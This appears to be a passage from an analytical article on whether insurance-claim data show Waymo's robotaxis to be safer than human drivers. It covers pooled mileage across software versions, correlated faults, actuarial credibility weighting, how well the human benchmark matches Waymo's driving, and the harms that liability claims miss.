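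*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software that the claim covers. This strict rule is sensible for certifying a particular release, but a company that updates often would have to restart its mileage count each time. Waymo pools miles across releases because splitting them would leave too few for each. It points out that studies of automatic emergency braking commonly pool different manufacturers' systems, and it uses separate tests to decide whether a new release is ready. Pooling is fine for judging whether Waymo has driven better than people so far, but it gives weaker evidence about how safe a future release will be.

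An assessor can also give old miles partial credit. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which a car with fixed software moves from winter to summer driving in one city. The assessor starts out 80% confident that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to only 89.9%, about as much as another 120 failure-free summer scenarios would.

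That exchange rate depends on the assumptions and can't be applied to Waymo's miles. The researchers also leave software updates for future work. Still, the example shows how quickly old evidence can lose value, even when the assessor is fairly sure the change did no harm.

### When one fault causes many claims

The Poisson model's other assumption, independence, is more doubtful for robotaxis than for people. If Waymo's software misjudges a certain kind of turn, every car in the fleet may make the same mistake, whereas one motorist's mistake has no effect on how a stranger drives.

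Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin at least 19 times from the start of the school year, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update the software. These were traffic violations, not insurance claims, but they show how events can come in clusters. Shared software also has an advantage, since one update can correct the whole fleet.

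If Waymo's nine property-damage claims came from three faults that caused three claims each, there would be only three independent events, and the range for the reduction in claims would widen from 78%–95% to about 66%–98%. If both injury claims came from one fault, the bottom of the injury range would fall from 73% to 58%. In both cases, Waymo would still have clearly fewer claims than human drivers. Nothing published suggests that the claims were connected, but the researchers could settle this by describing each one.

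Shared faults are a greater problem when a fleet has a clean record. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that doubt about whether tests are independent can eventually reduce confidence in the software, even as failure-free tests accumulate. A long clean run could mean that failures are very rare, or that successes come in streaks and the conditions for failure have yet to arise. The range around past claims also doesn't account for any new fault introduced by an update after the fleet drove those miles.

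### How insurers weigh a short record

An insurer has to quote a price even when a customer's record is too short to prove anything. The usual solution is to blend the customer's own claim rate with the average for similar customers:

Estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate, where Z = w/(w + K)

The credibility weight, Z, is the share of the estimate that comes from the customer's own record. The exposure, w, is the amount of driving that record covers. K is the average chance variation in one customer's results, divided by the variance of the true rates between customers. The insurer relies more on the average when noisy results make K large, and more on each customer's own record when large true differences between customers make K small.

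Suppose an insurer covers many robotaxi fleets that average 3 claims per million miles, and their true rates have a variance of 0.25. Under the Poisson model, the variance due to chance over one million miles equals the average rate, 3, so K = 3/0.25 = 12 million miles. A fleet with 2 claims per million over 3 million miles gets Z = 3/(3 + 12) = 0.2, and the insurer estimates its rate at 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.8 claims per million miles. At 12 million miles, the fleet's own record would count for half of the estimate. If the fleet keeps the same rate until it has driven 36 million miles in total, Z rises to 0.75 and the estimate falls to 2.25.

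Doyeon Jang applies this formula to Waymo in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (June 2026). Jang uses 648 crashes that Waymo reported under the SGO between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. These include crashes that other drivers caused, so the rates below are crash rates, not claim rates. Waymo had about 5.6 of these crashes per million miles, roughly 13 times its rate of liability claims in the 2024 study.

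| City | Crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Credibility weight | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

Austin has the highest crash rate but the fewest miles, so its estimate moves most of the way back to the four-city average. That average is Waymo's own, so the weights only measure how much one city's record should count relative to the others. The low weights therefore do not mean that Waymo might be as dangerous as human drivers.

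The weights are surprisingly low for so many crashes, and imply a K of about 56 million miles. If crashes in each city followed the Poisson model at a steady rate, K would be closer to 1 million, and even Austin's weight would be around 0.9. Jang instead measured chance variation from the differences between software versions and quarters within each city, and found far more than the Poisson model predicts. Some of that variation may reflect real changes in risk. But public records don't show how many miles each version drove, and about 99% of the crashes carry the same version label, so much of the variation may come from guesswork about the mileage.

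### Predicting a new city

An insurer also needs to set a price for a city where a fleet has never driven. To estimate it, Jang compared cities by road layout, population and human crash records, then gave more weight to Waymo's record in the cities most like the new one. For instance, Boston most resembles San Francisco, and Denver most resembles Austin.

The predictions are very uncertain. For Miami, the middle estimate is 0.68 crashes per million miles, with a 95% range from 0.045 to 11.3, a roughly 250-fold spread. The ranges for Boston (0.14 to 8.3) and Denver (0.20 to 3.9) are narrower but still too wide to help much in setting a price.

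The middle estimates also look too low. They run from 0.68 to 1.18 crashes per million miles, while the lowest rate in any city with actual driving is 2.9. This is probably because the paper's formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, the version involved in nearly all the crashes multiplies the crash rate by about six. Including that effect would raise the estimates to roughly 4 in Miami, 6 in Denver and 7 in Boston, in line with the existing cities.

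Jang also tested the approach by predicting each of the four cities from the other three. Models that allowed cities to differ did far better than one that used a single rate everywhere, but adding the measures of similarity brought no clear improvement. In simulations where similarity did matter, the fleet had to operate in about twelve cities for the test to reliably detect the advantage of using similarity over a simpler measure. More miles in the same four cities would not solve this, because the test would still have only four cities to compare.

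## Were the human and robotaxi miles comparable?

Luck is a poor explanation for Waymo's low claim counts, but an unfair benchmark could explain part of the gap. If Swiss Re's human drivers covered harder roads than Waymo, or drove further in a year than the researchers assumed, the human claim rate would be too high for the comparison and Waymo would look safer than it is. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that dividing crashes by miles isn't enough for a fair comparison, because the miles also have to match in place, road type and driving conditions. Several of the known mismatches probably make the human rate too low, which makes Waymo look worse by comparison. Others favor Waymo, and nobody has measured all of them.

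### How far insured people drive

The researchers estimated how far insured people drive from state averages, because Swiss Re's records count vehicle years, not miles.

Insurers like vehicle years because they are easy to check. According to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, actuaries look for a measure of exposure that is directly proportional to expected losses, objective, and cheap to obtain. Vehicle years are cheap to obtain, but they track expected losses poorly because a car that stays in the garage counts as much as a taxi.

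If people drive 10% further than the estimate, the true human claim rate is 9% lower than the reported one. State averages probably overstate how far people drive in San Francisco, where distances are short and many residents take transit, so the reported human rate there is probably too low. The direction of the error in the other cities is harder to guess.

According to the 2024 paper, the researchers would have had to underestimate human mileage by 49% to produce a false result. The published intervals seem to allow a larger error. The weakest of the four comparisons is between Waymo's injury claims and those of people driving newer cars. The human drivers would have had 21 claims, and the top of Waymo's 95% range is 7.2. To bring the human figure down to 7.2, people would have to drive about 2.9 times as far as Swiss Re assumed, making its mileage estimate about 65% too low.

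The published figures don't explain the difference. The researchers may have used a stricter test, since a 99.7% range for Waymo's two injury claims would give about 49%. Or they may have meant a smaller subset of the data, such as a single city. In any case, 49% is the more cautious number. Even at 49%, cars that Swiss Re assumed were driven 10,000 miles a year would have to be driven almost 20,000.

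Some safety researchers count one kind of crash as a substitute for measuring mileage. A study of automatic emergency braking might count how often other cars hit the equipped cars from behind, assuming that these crashes increase with distance driven and that the braking system doesn't affect them. Scanlon and colleagues doubt this would work for an automated driving system (ADS). The software controls all the driving, so it could affect every kind of crash, and Waymo's cars already differ from human-driven ones in how other drivers come to hit them from behind.

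### Home addresses and crash locations

Swiss Re grouped claims by the policyholder's home zip code, wherever the crash happened. If a commuter from the suburbs hits a parked car in downtown San Francisco, the claim counts toward the suburb's rate. A downtown resident who drives to Lake Tahoe and back without a crash adds several hundred easy miles to the downtown record. Both effects pull the rates for busy districts toward the regional average. Waymo drives a lot in busy districts, so this probably makes the human benchmark too low.

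Di Lillo and colleagues called their benchmark "mileage- and zip-code-calibrated". Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, describe the zip-code weighting as an approximate adjustment for location, and they developed a finer one for police-reported crashes. All five researchers worked at Waymo. Police records give the place of the crash instead of the driver's address, so the team could divide each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometers and calculate a human crash rate for each. They then averaged those rates, using Waymo's miles as the weights:

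Benchmark = Σ (Waymo miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) / Σ (Waymo miles in cell)

This is the same weighting that the claims study applies to cities, on a much smaller scale. An invented county with only two districts shows how it works:

| | Quiet district | Busy district | Whole county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human miles | 800 million | 200 million | 1 billion |
| Human crashes | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
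| Human crashes per million miles | 2 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Robotaxi miles | 6 million | 4 million | 10 million |
| Crashes expected from human drivers over the robotaxi's miles | 12 | 32 | 44 |

The matched benchmark is 4.4 crashes per million miles, 38% above the county average. If the robotaxis had 16 crashes, they would have 64% fewer than human drivers on the matched benchmark, but only 50% fewer on the county average. Matching can also make a company's record look worse. If the robotaxis had stayed in the quiet district, the matched benchmark would be 2 crashes per million miles, and a comparison with the county average would overstate their safety.

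Chen and colleagues applied the method to 21.9 million rider-only miles, using human crashes from 2022. The table shows how much the human crash rate changed when they adjusted it for Waymo's driving pattern.

| Type of crash | San Francisco | Phoenix area | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | +38% | +14% | +21% |
| Any injury | +38% | +19% | +34% |
| Air bag deployed | +32% | +12% | +24% |
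| Serious injury or death | +47% | +20% | −1% |
| Death | +10% | +16% | −7% |

Matching raised the human rate of police-reported crashes by between 14% and 38%. In San Francisco, the rate rose from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. The pattern is less consistent for serious crashes in Los Angeles, and there are too few fatal crashes in any of the three areas to be sure whether matching raised or lowered the rate.

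The finding suggests that correcting for what the zip codes miss would more likely raise the human claim rates than lower them. But it would be wrong to raise them by another 14% to 38%, because the zip-code weights already capture some of the same effect and insurance claims may not follow the same geographic pattern as police reports.

### Waymo's choice of streets

A robotaxi company chooses where to operate, and it makes sense to begin somewhere easy. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a southwestern neighborhood where human drivers crash less than elsewhere in the city. Chen and colleagues' matched benchmark for those miles was below the city average. The benchmark rose as Waymo expanded into the dense northeast, and according to Scanlon and colleagues, it eventually reached more than 30% above the average.

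In Arizona, too, matching raised the human rate more after Waymo expanded. It raised the rate by only 1% for the early fleet of Chrysler Pacifica minivans, which drove 909,000 miles in the suburb of Chandler, and by 14% for the Jaguars that later covered more of the Phoenix area. A study that combines early and late miles needs weights that reflect both periods, and a claims study of any new operator should check for the same pattern.

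Even a small cell contains both easy and difficult streets. If Waymo's software routes its cars around a dangerous junction that most people drive through, the benchmark includes a risk that those cars avoided, which favors Waymo. Chen and colleagues acknowledge such hidden differences, and the public data are too coarse to measure them. Removing this advantage entirely would be a mistake, though, because choosing the safer route is part of driving well.

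### Freeways

Human drivers' insured miles include freeways, while Waymo's miles in the claims studies were almost entirely on other roads, mostly with speed limits of up to 50 mph. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets because they have no junctions, parked cars or pedestrians. Including them therefore lowers the human claim rate, which puts Waymo at a disadvantage in the comparison.

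Chen and colleagues mention this briefly, but write that the missing correction made the estimate of the human crash rate on surface streets "conservatively high". They presumably meant "conservatively low", since a high estimate would favor Waymo.

The size of the effect depends on how much freeway driving Swiss Re's policyholders do. If they drove a third of their miles on freeways, and their claim rate there was a third of their rate on streets, the street rate would be about 29% higher than their overall rate. Using the street rate as the human benchmark for property damage would raise it from 3.08 to about 4.0 claims per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would rise from 88% to 91%.

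Waymo has carried passengers on freeways since 2025, which makes its driving more comparable to that of ordinary motorists, who use both streets and freeways. But the change could also lower Waymo's overall claim rate without any improvement in its driving. Suppose it has 0.4 claims per million miles on streets and 0.1 on freeways. If freeways grow from none to a quarter of its miles, its overall rate falls by 19%, to 0.325. Freeway crashes also happen at higher speeds, so a few claims could be very expensive even if claims are infrequent.

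The next claims study should report results for surface streets and freeways separately, with a human benchmark for each. Waymo plans to do this in its crash research, but for now it compares only surface streets because it has too few freeway miles.

### Night driving and bad weather

Waymo's taxis work late. Chen and colleagues compared their hours in San Francisco with human traffic from 2016, the most recent year with suitable data:

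| Time of day | Share of Waymo's miles | Share of human miles | Human crash rate (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am to 6 am | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6 am to 9 am | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
| 9 am to 3:30 pm | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30 pm to 6:30 pm | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 pm to 3 am | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

The last column covers police-reported crashes. Adjusting the human crash rate to match the hours when Waymo drives raises it by 7% for these crashes and by 16% for crashes in which an air bag deployed. It lowers the rate by 2% for fatal crashes, though that estimate is very uncertain. The claims study made no such adjustment, which again probably makes Waymo look less safe by comparison. The researchers calculated the effects of place and time separately, so their percentages can't be multiplied together.

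*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* takes the opposite view and argues that night driving gives robotaxis an advantage because they meet fewer other road users. Both views could be right, since the streets may be easier at night while the people driving on them are more likely to be tired or drunk. Adjusting for time of day makes sense when estimating how many crashes ordinary drivers would have had on those trips. It makes less sense when judging whether the software drives better than a sober person, because the adjusted human crash rate includes more crashes caused by drinking.

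Weather biases the comparison in Waymo's favor because its cars stop operating when fog, rain or blowing sand passes certain limits, while many people keep driving. Chen and colleagues say that such weather is rare in Waymo's cities, and that they couldn't adjust for it because nobody records how far people drive in it. A rough calculation suggests the effect is small. If 1% of human miles were in weather that Waymo avoids, and the claim rate was three times as high in that weather, the human benchmark would be only about 2% too high. The effect would be larger in a city with long, snowy winters.

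### Pandemic years, young drivers and newer cars

Swiss Re's human claims for the 2024 study run from 2017 to 2022, so they include the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people drove much less. About 85% of Waymo's miles came after the first study, in busier traffic. If the researchers used normal annual mileage for the pandemic years, they counted miles that nobody drove, which made the human claim rate too low. For example, if claims per car fell by 25% in two of the six years, the six-year average would be about 8% too low. If they used the true mileage, the direction of the bias is less clear, because emptier roads have fewer cars to hit but also make speeding easier.

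Including teenagers and other high-risk drivers raises the human benchmark. If drivers under 25 covered 10% of the miles and had twice the claim rate of everyone else, leaving them out would lower the benchmark by 9%. They belong in a benchmark for existing traffic, but a 45-year-old with a clean record should expect switching to a robotaxi to reduce their risk by less than the headline figure.

The latest-generation benchmark, which is about a fifth lower, may still be a little too high. People tend to drive new cars further than old ones, so if Swiss Re assumed the same annual mileage for both, it overstated the newer cars' claim rate. If owners drive the newer cars 20% further than assumed, Waymo's reduction falls from 86% to 83% for property damage and from 90% to 89% for injuries.

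### Would taxi drivers have more claims?

Waymo runs a commercial service, but Swiss Re compared it with private motorists. People who drive for a living might be better drivers because they get more practice, or worse because they are tired and often looking for a passenger. If taxi and ride-hailing drivers have more claims per mile than private motorists, this comparison understates Waymo's advantage over the drivers it most directly replaces.

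*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, by Joyce Chen and Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, offers a partial test of comparability. In 2020, Uber reported 2,158 crashes in San Francisco over 139 million miles, or 15.5 per million miles. The two university studies of leased ride-hailing cars found 36.2 and 50.5 crashes per million miles in the same city. This threefold spread is probably due more to differences in how each source detects and counts minor crashes than to differences between the drivers.

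None of these rates is comparable with liability claims, because they include crashes that other people caused. But Uber's reports record who was mainly responsible. The Uber driver was primarily at fault in 494 crashes, the other party in 1,183, and Uber left 481 undetermined. Uber drivers were therefore at fault in between 3.6 and 7.0 crashes per million miles, depending on how many of the undetermined crashes were their fault. Swiss Re's benchmark for private motorists is 3.08 property-damage claims per million miles.

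Someone alleged an injury in 518 of the crashes. If fault was divided the same way in those crashes, Uber drivers caused between 0.9 and 1.7 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.04 injury claims for private motorists.

This is only weak support for the idea that a taxi benchmark would be higher. Swiss Re's figures are averages over four cities, and San Francisco has an unusually high crash rate, so its private motorists may well have as many claims as its Uber drivers. There are also problems with the Uber data:

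- Uber drivers may not have reported every crash, and some at-fault crashes would never have led to a paid claim.
- The mileage covers trips that began and ended in San Francisco, while the crash count covers every crash in the city. A crash on the way to the airport, which is outside the city, would count, but the miles of that trip would not.
- Traffic in 2020 was far from normal.

Chen and Shladover couldn't use a later year because Uber and Lyft had redacted too much of their data for 2021. Lyft's 2020 report was only 30% complete. Chen and Shladover also note that ride-hailing drivers tend to be younger, are more often male and work longer hours than other drivers. This is a good reason to expect a higher rate, even if these data can't prove it.

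The Uber figures allow a strict check on Waymo's property-damage result. Waymo drove about 7.1 million of its 25.3 million miles in San Francisco. If all nine of its property-damage claims had come from there, its rate would have been 1.3 per million miles, and even the upper end of the 95% range, 2.4, would be below the lowest estimate for Uber drivers. The same check is inconclusive for injuries. Two claims would give a rate of 0.28 per million miles, but the upper end of the range is 1.0, just above Uber's lowest estimate of 0.9.

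### How much bias would erase the result

These errors matter only through their combined effect on the human claim rate, so we can calculate how large that effect would have to be to explain Waymo's lower rate. The table gives two thresholds. At the first, the human rate falls to the top of Waymo's 95% range, and chance could plausibly explain the remaining difference. At the second, the two rates are equal.

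| Comparison | Human rate too high by a factor of (luck becomes plausible) | Human rate too high by a factor of (rates are equal) |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage, all cars | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| Bodily injury, all cars | 3.6 | 13 |
| Property damage, newer cars | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Bodily injury, newer cars | 2.9 | 10.5 |

For comparison, the assumptions below are deliberately pessimistic and treat every error as favoring Waymo. Only the figure for newer cars comes from the study.

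| Assumption | Human rate multiplied by |
|---|---|
| People drive 25% further than Swiss Re estimated | 0.80 |
| Only newer cars count | 0.81 |
| The riskiest drivers don't count | 0.85 |
| Waymo avoids the worst weather and the hardest streets | 0.90 |
| Combined | 0.50 |

Together these would halve the human rates, to about 39 property-damage claims and 13 injury claims over Waymo's miles. Waymo would still have had 77% fewer property-damage claims and 85% fewer injury claims. Both human figures would also remain well above the upper ends of Waymo's ranges, 17 and 7.

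The pessimistic case leaves out the factors that would make the reductions larger, including freeways, night driving and the blurring effect of home zip codes. Differences in the miles driven could therefore plausibly change the reductions by about ten percentage points, but they are very unlikely to explain most of the gap. They matter much more for an operator whose claim rate is, say, 20% below the human rate, because a mileage error that hardly affects Waymo's result could erase that operator's advantage.

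### What odometers and telematics would fix

The simplest improvement would be to replace estimated mileage with odometer readings from each insured car, which insurers could collect when a policy starts and ends. The readings would correct the figures for the pandemic years and show whether newer cars are driven more miles, but they would not show where or when people drove.

Telematics data would make the human and robotaxi miles more comparable. Telematics devices and phone apps record a car's location, speed and time of travel, and some insurers use them to set prices. With these data, Swiss Re could assign miles to the streets where people drove them, separate freeways from other roads and match the hours when Waymo's cars drove. The researchers would also need a crash location for each claim. Otherwise, they would still have to rely on home addresses for the claims.

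Scanlon and colleagues list telematics, along with dashcams and professional fleets, among the sources researchers have already used for human benchmarks. Its main drawback is that drivers often agree to tracking in return for a discount, which appeals more to those who expect a good score. Tracked drivers may also drive more carefully because they know the insurer is watching. They would probably file fewer claims than ordinary drivers, so researchers would do best to use telematics to correct the mileage and still count claims from all policyholders.

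### The RAVE checklist

The Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist is the closest thing to a standard for these comparisons. It grew out of a two-day meeting of researchers in Washington in January 2024, and *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) sets out its fifteen recommendations. Waymo says work is under way to make it an international standard.

Seven of the fifteen authors worked for companies developing automated vehicles, four of them at Waymo. Another was Di Lillo of Swiss Re, and two were from IIHS. Some of the authors therefore helped write rules for evaluating their own work, but the rules are sensible and in places quite demanding.

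The checklist's first recommendation is to make the crashes and the exposure compatible on both sides of the comparison, either by selecting similar data, such as crashes on surface streets only, or by reweighting, as Chen and colleagues did. Where a bias remains, the recommendation is to test how much it could change the result, or to choose the assumption that makes the automated system look less safe. Other recommendations cover statistical uncertainty, a precise description of the vehicles and where they operate, and caution about using minor crashes to predict serious ones.

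The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, because the same gain in miles per crash can mean different reductions in the crash rate. Suppose one system drives 1 million miles per crash and its human benchmark is 750,000, while another drives 500,000 and its benchmark is 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles further between crashes than people do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

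The 2024 claims study follows much of this advice, but it doesn't describe the benchmark data well enough because it doesn't publish a human claim rate for each city. Swiss Re's records can stay private, since under the checklist researchers need only explain their steps well enough that someone with the same data could repeat them.

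## Which harms do liability claims miss or miscount?

Even if the miles matched perfectly, liability claims would measure alleged or accepted responsibility rather than harm. Waymo's cars had 241 collisions over the miles in the 2024 study, according to NBC Bay Area. Waymo reported an injury in 28 crashes over those miles, but the study counts only two injury claims.

The count of 28 is broad. Waymo (2025) explains in the release notes for its crash data that its reviewers read each case and included injuries of unknown severity, even those mentioned only in the written account of the crash. The count also includes crashes that other people caused, and claims from those normally go to the other driver's insurer. Some injured people never claim, and the study leaves out claims that Waymo was unlikely to pay.

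### Responsibility and harm

After a collision, an adjuster assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility, which Di Lillo and colleagues note is distinct from legal fault. Their payment rule does not take the percentage into account, so a driver who was 20% responsible and paid counts the same as one who was entirely responsible.

State law also affects whether a partly responsible driver pays anything. Suppose a robotaxi is 30% responsible for a crash, and the other driver, who is 70% responsible, loses $10,000. In California or Arizona, the other driver can recover $3,000. In Texas, they get nothing, because the state bars claims by anyone more than half responsible. The same crash therefore adds a claim in Los Angeles but not in Austin, so claim rates in different cities measure slightly different things. This doesn't bias the comparison with human drivers, who face the same law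 in each city.

Counting crashes by responsibility helps in judging software because it excludes crashes that the software could do little about. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* reports that Waymo's cars were stationary in 55% of their crashes, and a car waiting at a red light can't do much to avoid being hit from behind. If researchers counted every collision, a robotaxi company could look dangerous because it operates among careless drivers.

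*Initial Indications* infers that the other driver was at fault in all those crashes. That is probably right for most of them, but a car that has just braked hard for no good reason is also stationary when someone hits it. Adjusters usually blame the driver behind, so needless hard braking can cause crashes without adding to the claim count.

Early test vehicles seem to have had this problem. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 analysis of twelve crashes, found the automated car at fault in only one. In most of the others, the other driver had expected the car to behave differently. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, which covers crashes from September 2014 to March 2017, found that conventional cars ran into the back of automated ones about twice as often as they hit each other that way. These were prototypes from several companies, so the results are weak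 evidence about Waymo's current software. Still, Waymo's own airbag figures show a relatively small improvement in front-to-rear crashes.

Counting only the crashes a fleet is responsible for also hides differences in defensive driving. For example, other people's mistakes might put two robotaxi fleets in 100 dangerous situations each. If one fleet avoids a crash in 90 of them and the other in only 40, they have 10 and 60 crashes. But if adjusters blame the other drivers every time, both fleets have a perfect liability claims record.

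Many such crashes are avoidable. In simulations by Waymo (2022), a model of a sober driver who never looks away from the danger prevented 62.5% of crashes by braking or swerving, while Waymo's software prevented 75%. These are simulated results from the company that makes the software, but they suggest that counting avoidable crashes would not make Waymo look worse than an attentive person. Waymo also reports that its cars have fewer serious collisions than human drivers, regardless of fault.

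On January 23, 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The child had minor injuries, according to Education Week (2026). An adjuster handling such a case has to divide the blame between the car and the pedestrian. A safety engineer would also want to know whether a careful driver would have driven more slowly outside a school, and the adjuster's division of blame may not show that.

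A rough calculation limits how much of Waymo's fault the claims could have missed. About 232 of Waymo's 241 collisions led to no property-damage claim in the study. If Waymo's driving had contributed to one in ten of those, adding them would raise its count from nine to 32, still 59% below the 78 expected from human drivers. The human figure would rise too, since people also brake oddly and fail to avoid other drivers' mistakes.

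Liability claims miss the injuries that human drivers cause themselves, which are a large category of harm. When a drunk driver hits a tree and breaks a leg, the driver can't claim against their own liability policy, so the injury never enters Swiss Re's human benchmark for bodily injury. If a robotaxi hits the same tree, the injured person is a passenger and can claim. The comparison therefore understates how much injury people would avoid by letting the software drive.

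### Claims that close without payment

The human benchmark should follow the same payment rule as Waymo's count, but it isn't clear from the published descriptions whether it does. In the preprint of the 2023 study, Di Lillo and colleagues state the rule for the study as a whole, which suggests that they applied it to both sides. But when they describe the benchmark, they don't say whether they removed human claims that closed unpaid. The 2024 paper describes its benchmark as including all third-party claims.

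If the human benchmark includes unpaid claims but Waymo's count does not, the human rate is too high for a fair comparison. Nobody has published the share of unpaid claims in Swiss Re's records, so the table shows the effect of several possible shares.

| Share of human claims that closed unpaid | Expected property-damage claims | Waymo's reduction | Expected injury claims | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
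| None, or already removed | 78 | 88% | 26 | 92% |
| 15% | 66 | 86% | 22 | 91% |
| 30% | 55 | 84% | 18 | 89% |
| 50% | 39 | 77% | 13 | 85% |

The effect is likely a few percentage points, though it becomes more noticeable when combined with other errors. The previous section's pessimistic assumptions about mileage and driving conditions halved the human rates. Removing another 30% would leave about 27 property-damage claims and 9 injury claims, and Waymo's reductions would fall to 67% and 78%. Both human figures would still be above the tops of Waymo's ranges, which are 17 and 7.

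Swiss Re and Waymo could settle this by explaining in one sentence how they built the benchmark. Publishing both versions would be even better, because a count of all claims, paid or not, depends less on judgments about which claims will lead to payment.

Open claims are a related problem. Di Lillo and colleagues acknowledge that more claims could emerge, but argue that late ones are less likely for Waymo because it can detect a collision soon after it happens. This is a good argument for scrapes an ordinary driver might not notice or mention, but a weaker one for an injured person who waits a year to hire a lawyer, because Waymo's knowledge of the crash doesn't make that person act sooner.

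People injured in California, Arizona and Texas generally have two years to sue. The last collisions in the 2024 study happened in July 2024, so the deadline has now passed for most of the people involved. Swiss Re and Waymo should be able to publish a nearly final count, including the outcomes of the two injury claims that were still open.

### Why people claim, settle or give up

Two drivers who do the same damage won't always face the same number of claims. The person each driver hits has to decide whether claiming is worth the trouble, and the insurer has to decide whether to pay. Both decisions may be different when the claim is against a robotaxi company.

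Waymo's clearest advantage is its recordings. Its cars film their surroundings constantly, while many motorists have only their own account of what happened. A human driver's insurer will sometimes pay a doubtful claim that it can't disprove, but Waymo can check the video and refuse. Waymo's claim count may therefore reflect responsibility more accurately than the human count, but it would also be lower than the count for a human who drove equally well.

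Waymo could also pay for a scraped door without involving an insurer. If the claims data omitted such payments, Waymo's count would be too low. But human drivers also settle privately, and have a strong reason to, because a claim can raise their premiums. Without data on how often each does this, it is hard to say which count is lowered more.

The 2024 study leaves non-contact events out of Waymo's count, such as a passenger hitting their head when the car brakes suddenly or a cyclist falling after swerving away from a robotaxi. Di Lillo and colleagues had listed as a weakness of police reports, compared with claims, that they miss non-collision injuries. If the human benchmark still includes these events, the two counts don't cover the same things. Robotaxi passengers may not be holding on to anything, so injuries from braking should be counted separately.

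A count of car insurance claims could miss a case in which the victim blames a faulty brake or sensor and sues the company that made it, because that claim may fall under a different kind of insurance. The law firm Covington (2023) explains that in most states, crash victims seek compensation from a negligent driver, but when a vehicle malfunction causes the crash, they bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer. It calls the existing system "a somewhat awkward fit" for fully self-driving vehicles.

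Other factors probably raise Waymo's claim count, including its ability to pay. Many motorists carry little insurance and have few assets, so a lawyer who works for a share of the payout may turn down a case against them. A case against Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, is more attractive even if the injury is the same.

Liability claims may also miss more injuries to people inside human-driven cars than inside robotaxis. People often drive alone or with their families, and a passenger may be reluctant to claim against a parent or spouse. A robotaxi passenger has no such relationship with Waymo. Robotaxis drive many miles empty, though, so this effect is smaller than it would be if they always carried a passenger.

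In experiments, people usually blame an automated system more than a human driver who does the same thing with the same result. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) found a similar tendency in judges, who rated identical injuries as more serious when a self-driving vehicle caused them than when a human-driven one did. Few car claims reach a judge, but insurers decide what to offer partly by guessing what a court would do. This bias could therefore lead Waymo to pay claims that a motorist's insurer would contest.

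### A check using Waymo's own drivers

Nobody has measured these pressures separately, but the 2023 study contains a test of their combined effect. Waymo's trained drivers covered 14.4 million miles with the software switched off. People making claims over their driving faced the same wealthy defendant as people making claims over the driverless cars, and the researchers applied the same payment rule to both.

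The table compares their claims per million miles with the human benchmark for those miles and with the driverless results from 2024. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| | Human benchmark | Waymo's human drivers | Waymo's driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.34 | 2.22 (1.52 to 3.13) | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.68) |
| Bodily injury | 1.01 | 0.55 (0.24 to 1.09) | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.29) |

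Waymo's human drivers had 34% fewer property-damage claims than the benchmark and 45% fewer injury claims, although the injury result could be luck. Some of this difference is probably good driving by trained professionals. If all of it instead came from Waymo's recordings, its handling of claims or a benchmark inflated by unpaid claims, the 2024 benchmark would need to be lowered by the same percentages, to about 52 property-damage claims and 14 injury claims. Waymo's driverless cars would still have 83% fewer property-damage claims and 86% fewer injury claims than this lower benchmark.

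Comparing the driverless cars directly with Waymo's own drivers gives much the same result without Swiss Re's records. The driverless cars had 84% fewer property-damage claims and 86% fewer injury claims per mile. The ranges for property damage are far apart. Those for injuries overlap slightly, but the injury rates work out to about eight claims over the human drivers' 14.4 million miles and two over the driverless cars' 25.3 million. If the true rates were equal, a split at least that lopsided toward the human drivers would occur less than 1% of the time.

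The human-driven miles in this test come from data-collection drives in San Francisco and Phoenix only, and many were driven several years before the driverless ones. The routes may have been harder or easier than the driverless routes. The test drivers also carried no paying passengers, which should have kept their injury claims down. Even so, this test is the best evidence available that claims handling doesn't explain Waymo's low counts, and a new study should repeat it.

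### The cost of a claim is a poor measure of injury

A sore neck and a death each count as one injury claim. Di Lillo and colleagues didn't separate injuries by severity because insurers' records show what a claim cost, not how badly someone was hurt. Comparing total payouts doesn't solve this problem, since a claim's cost can be a poor measure of how severe the injury was.

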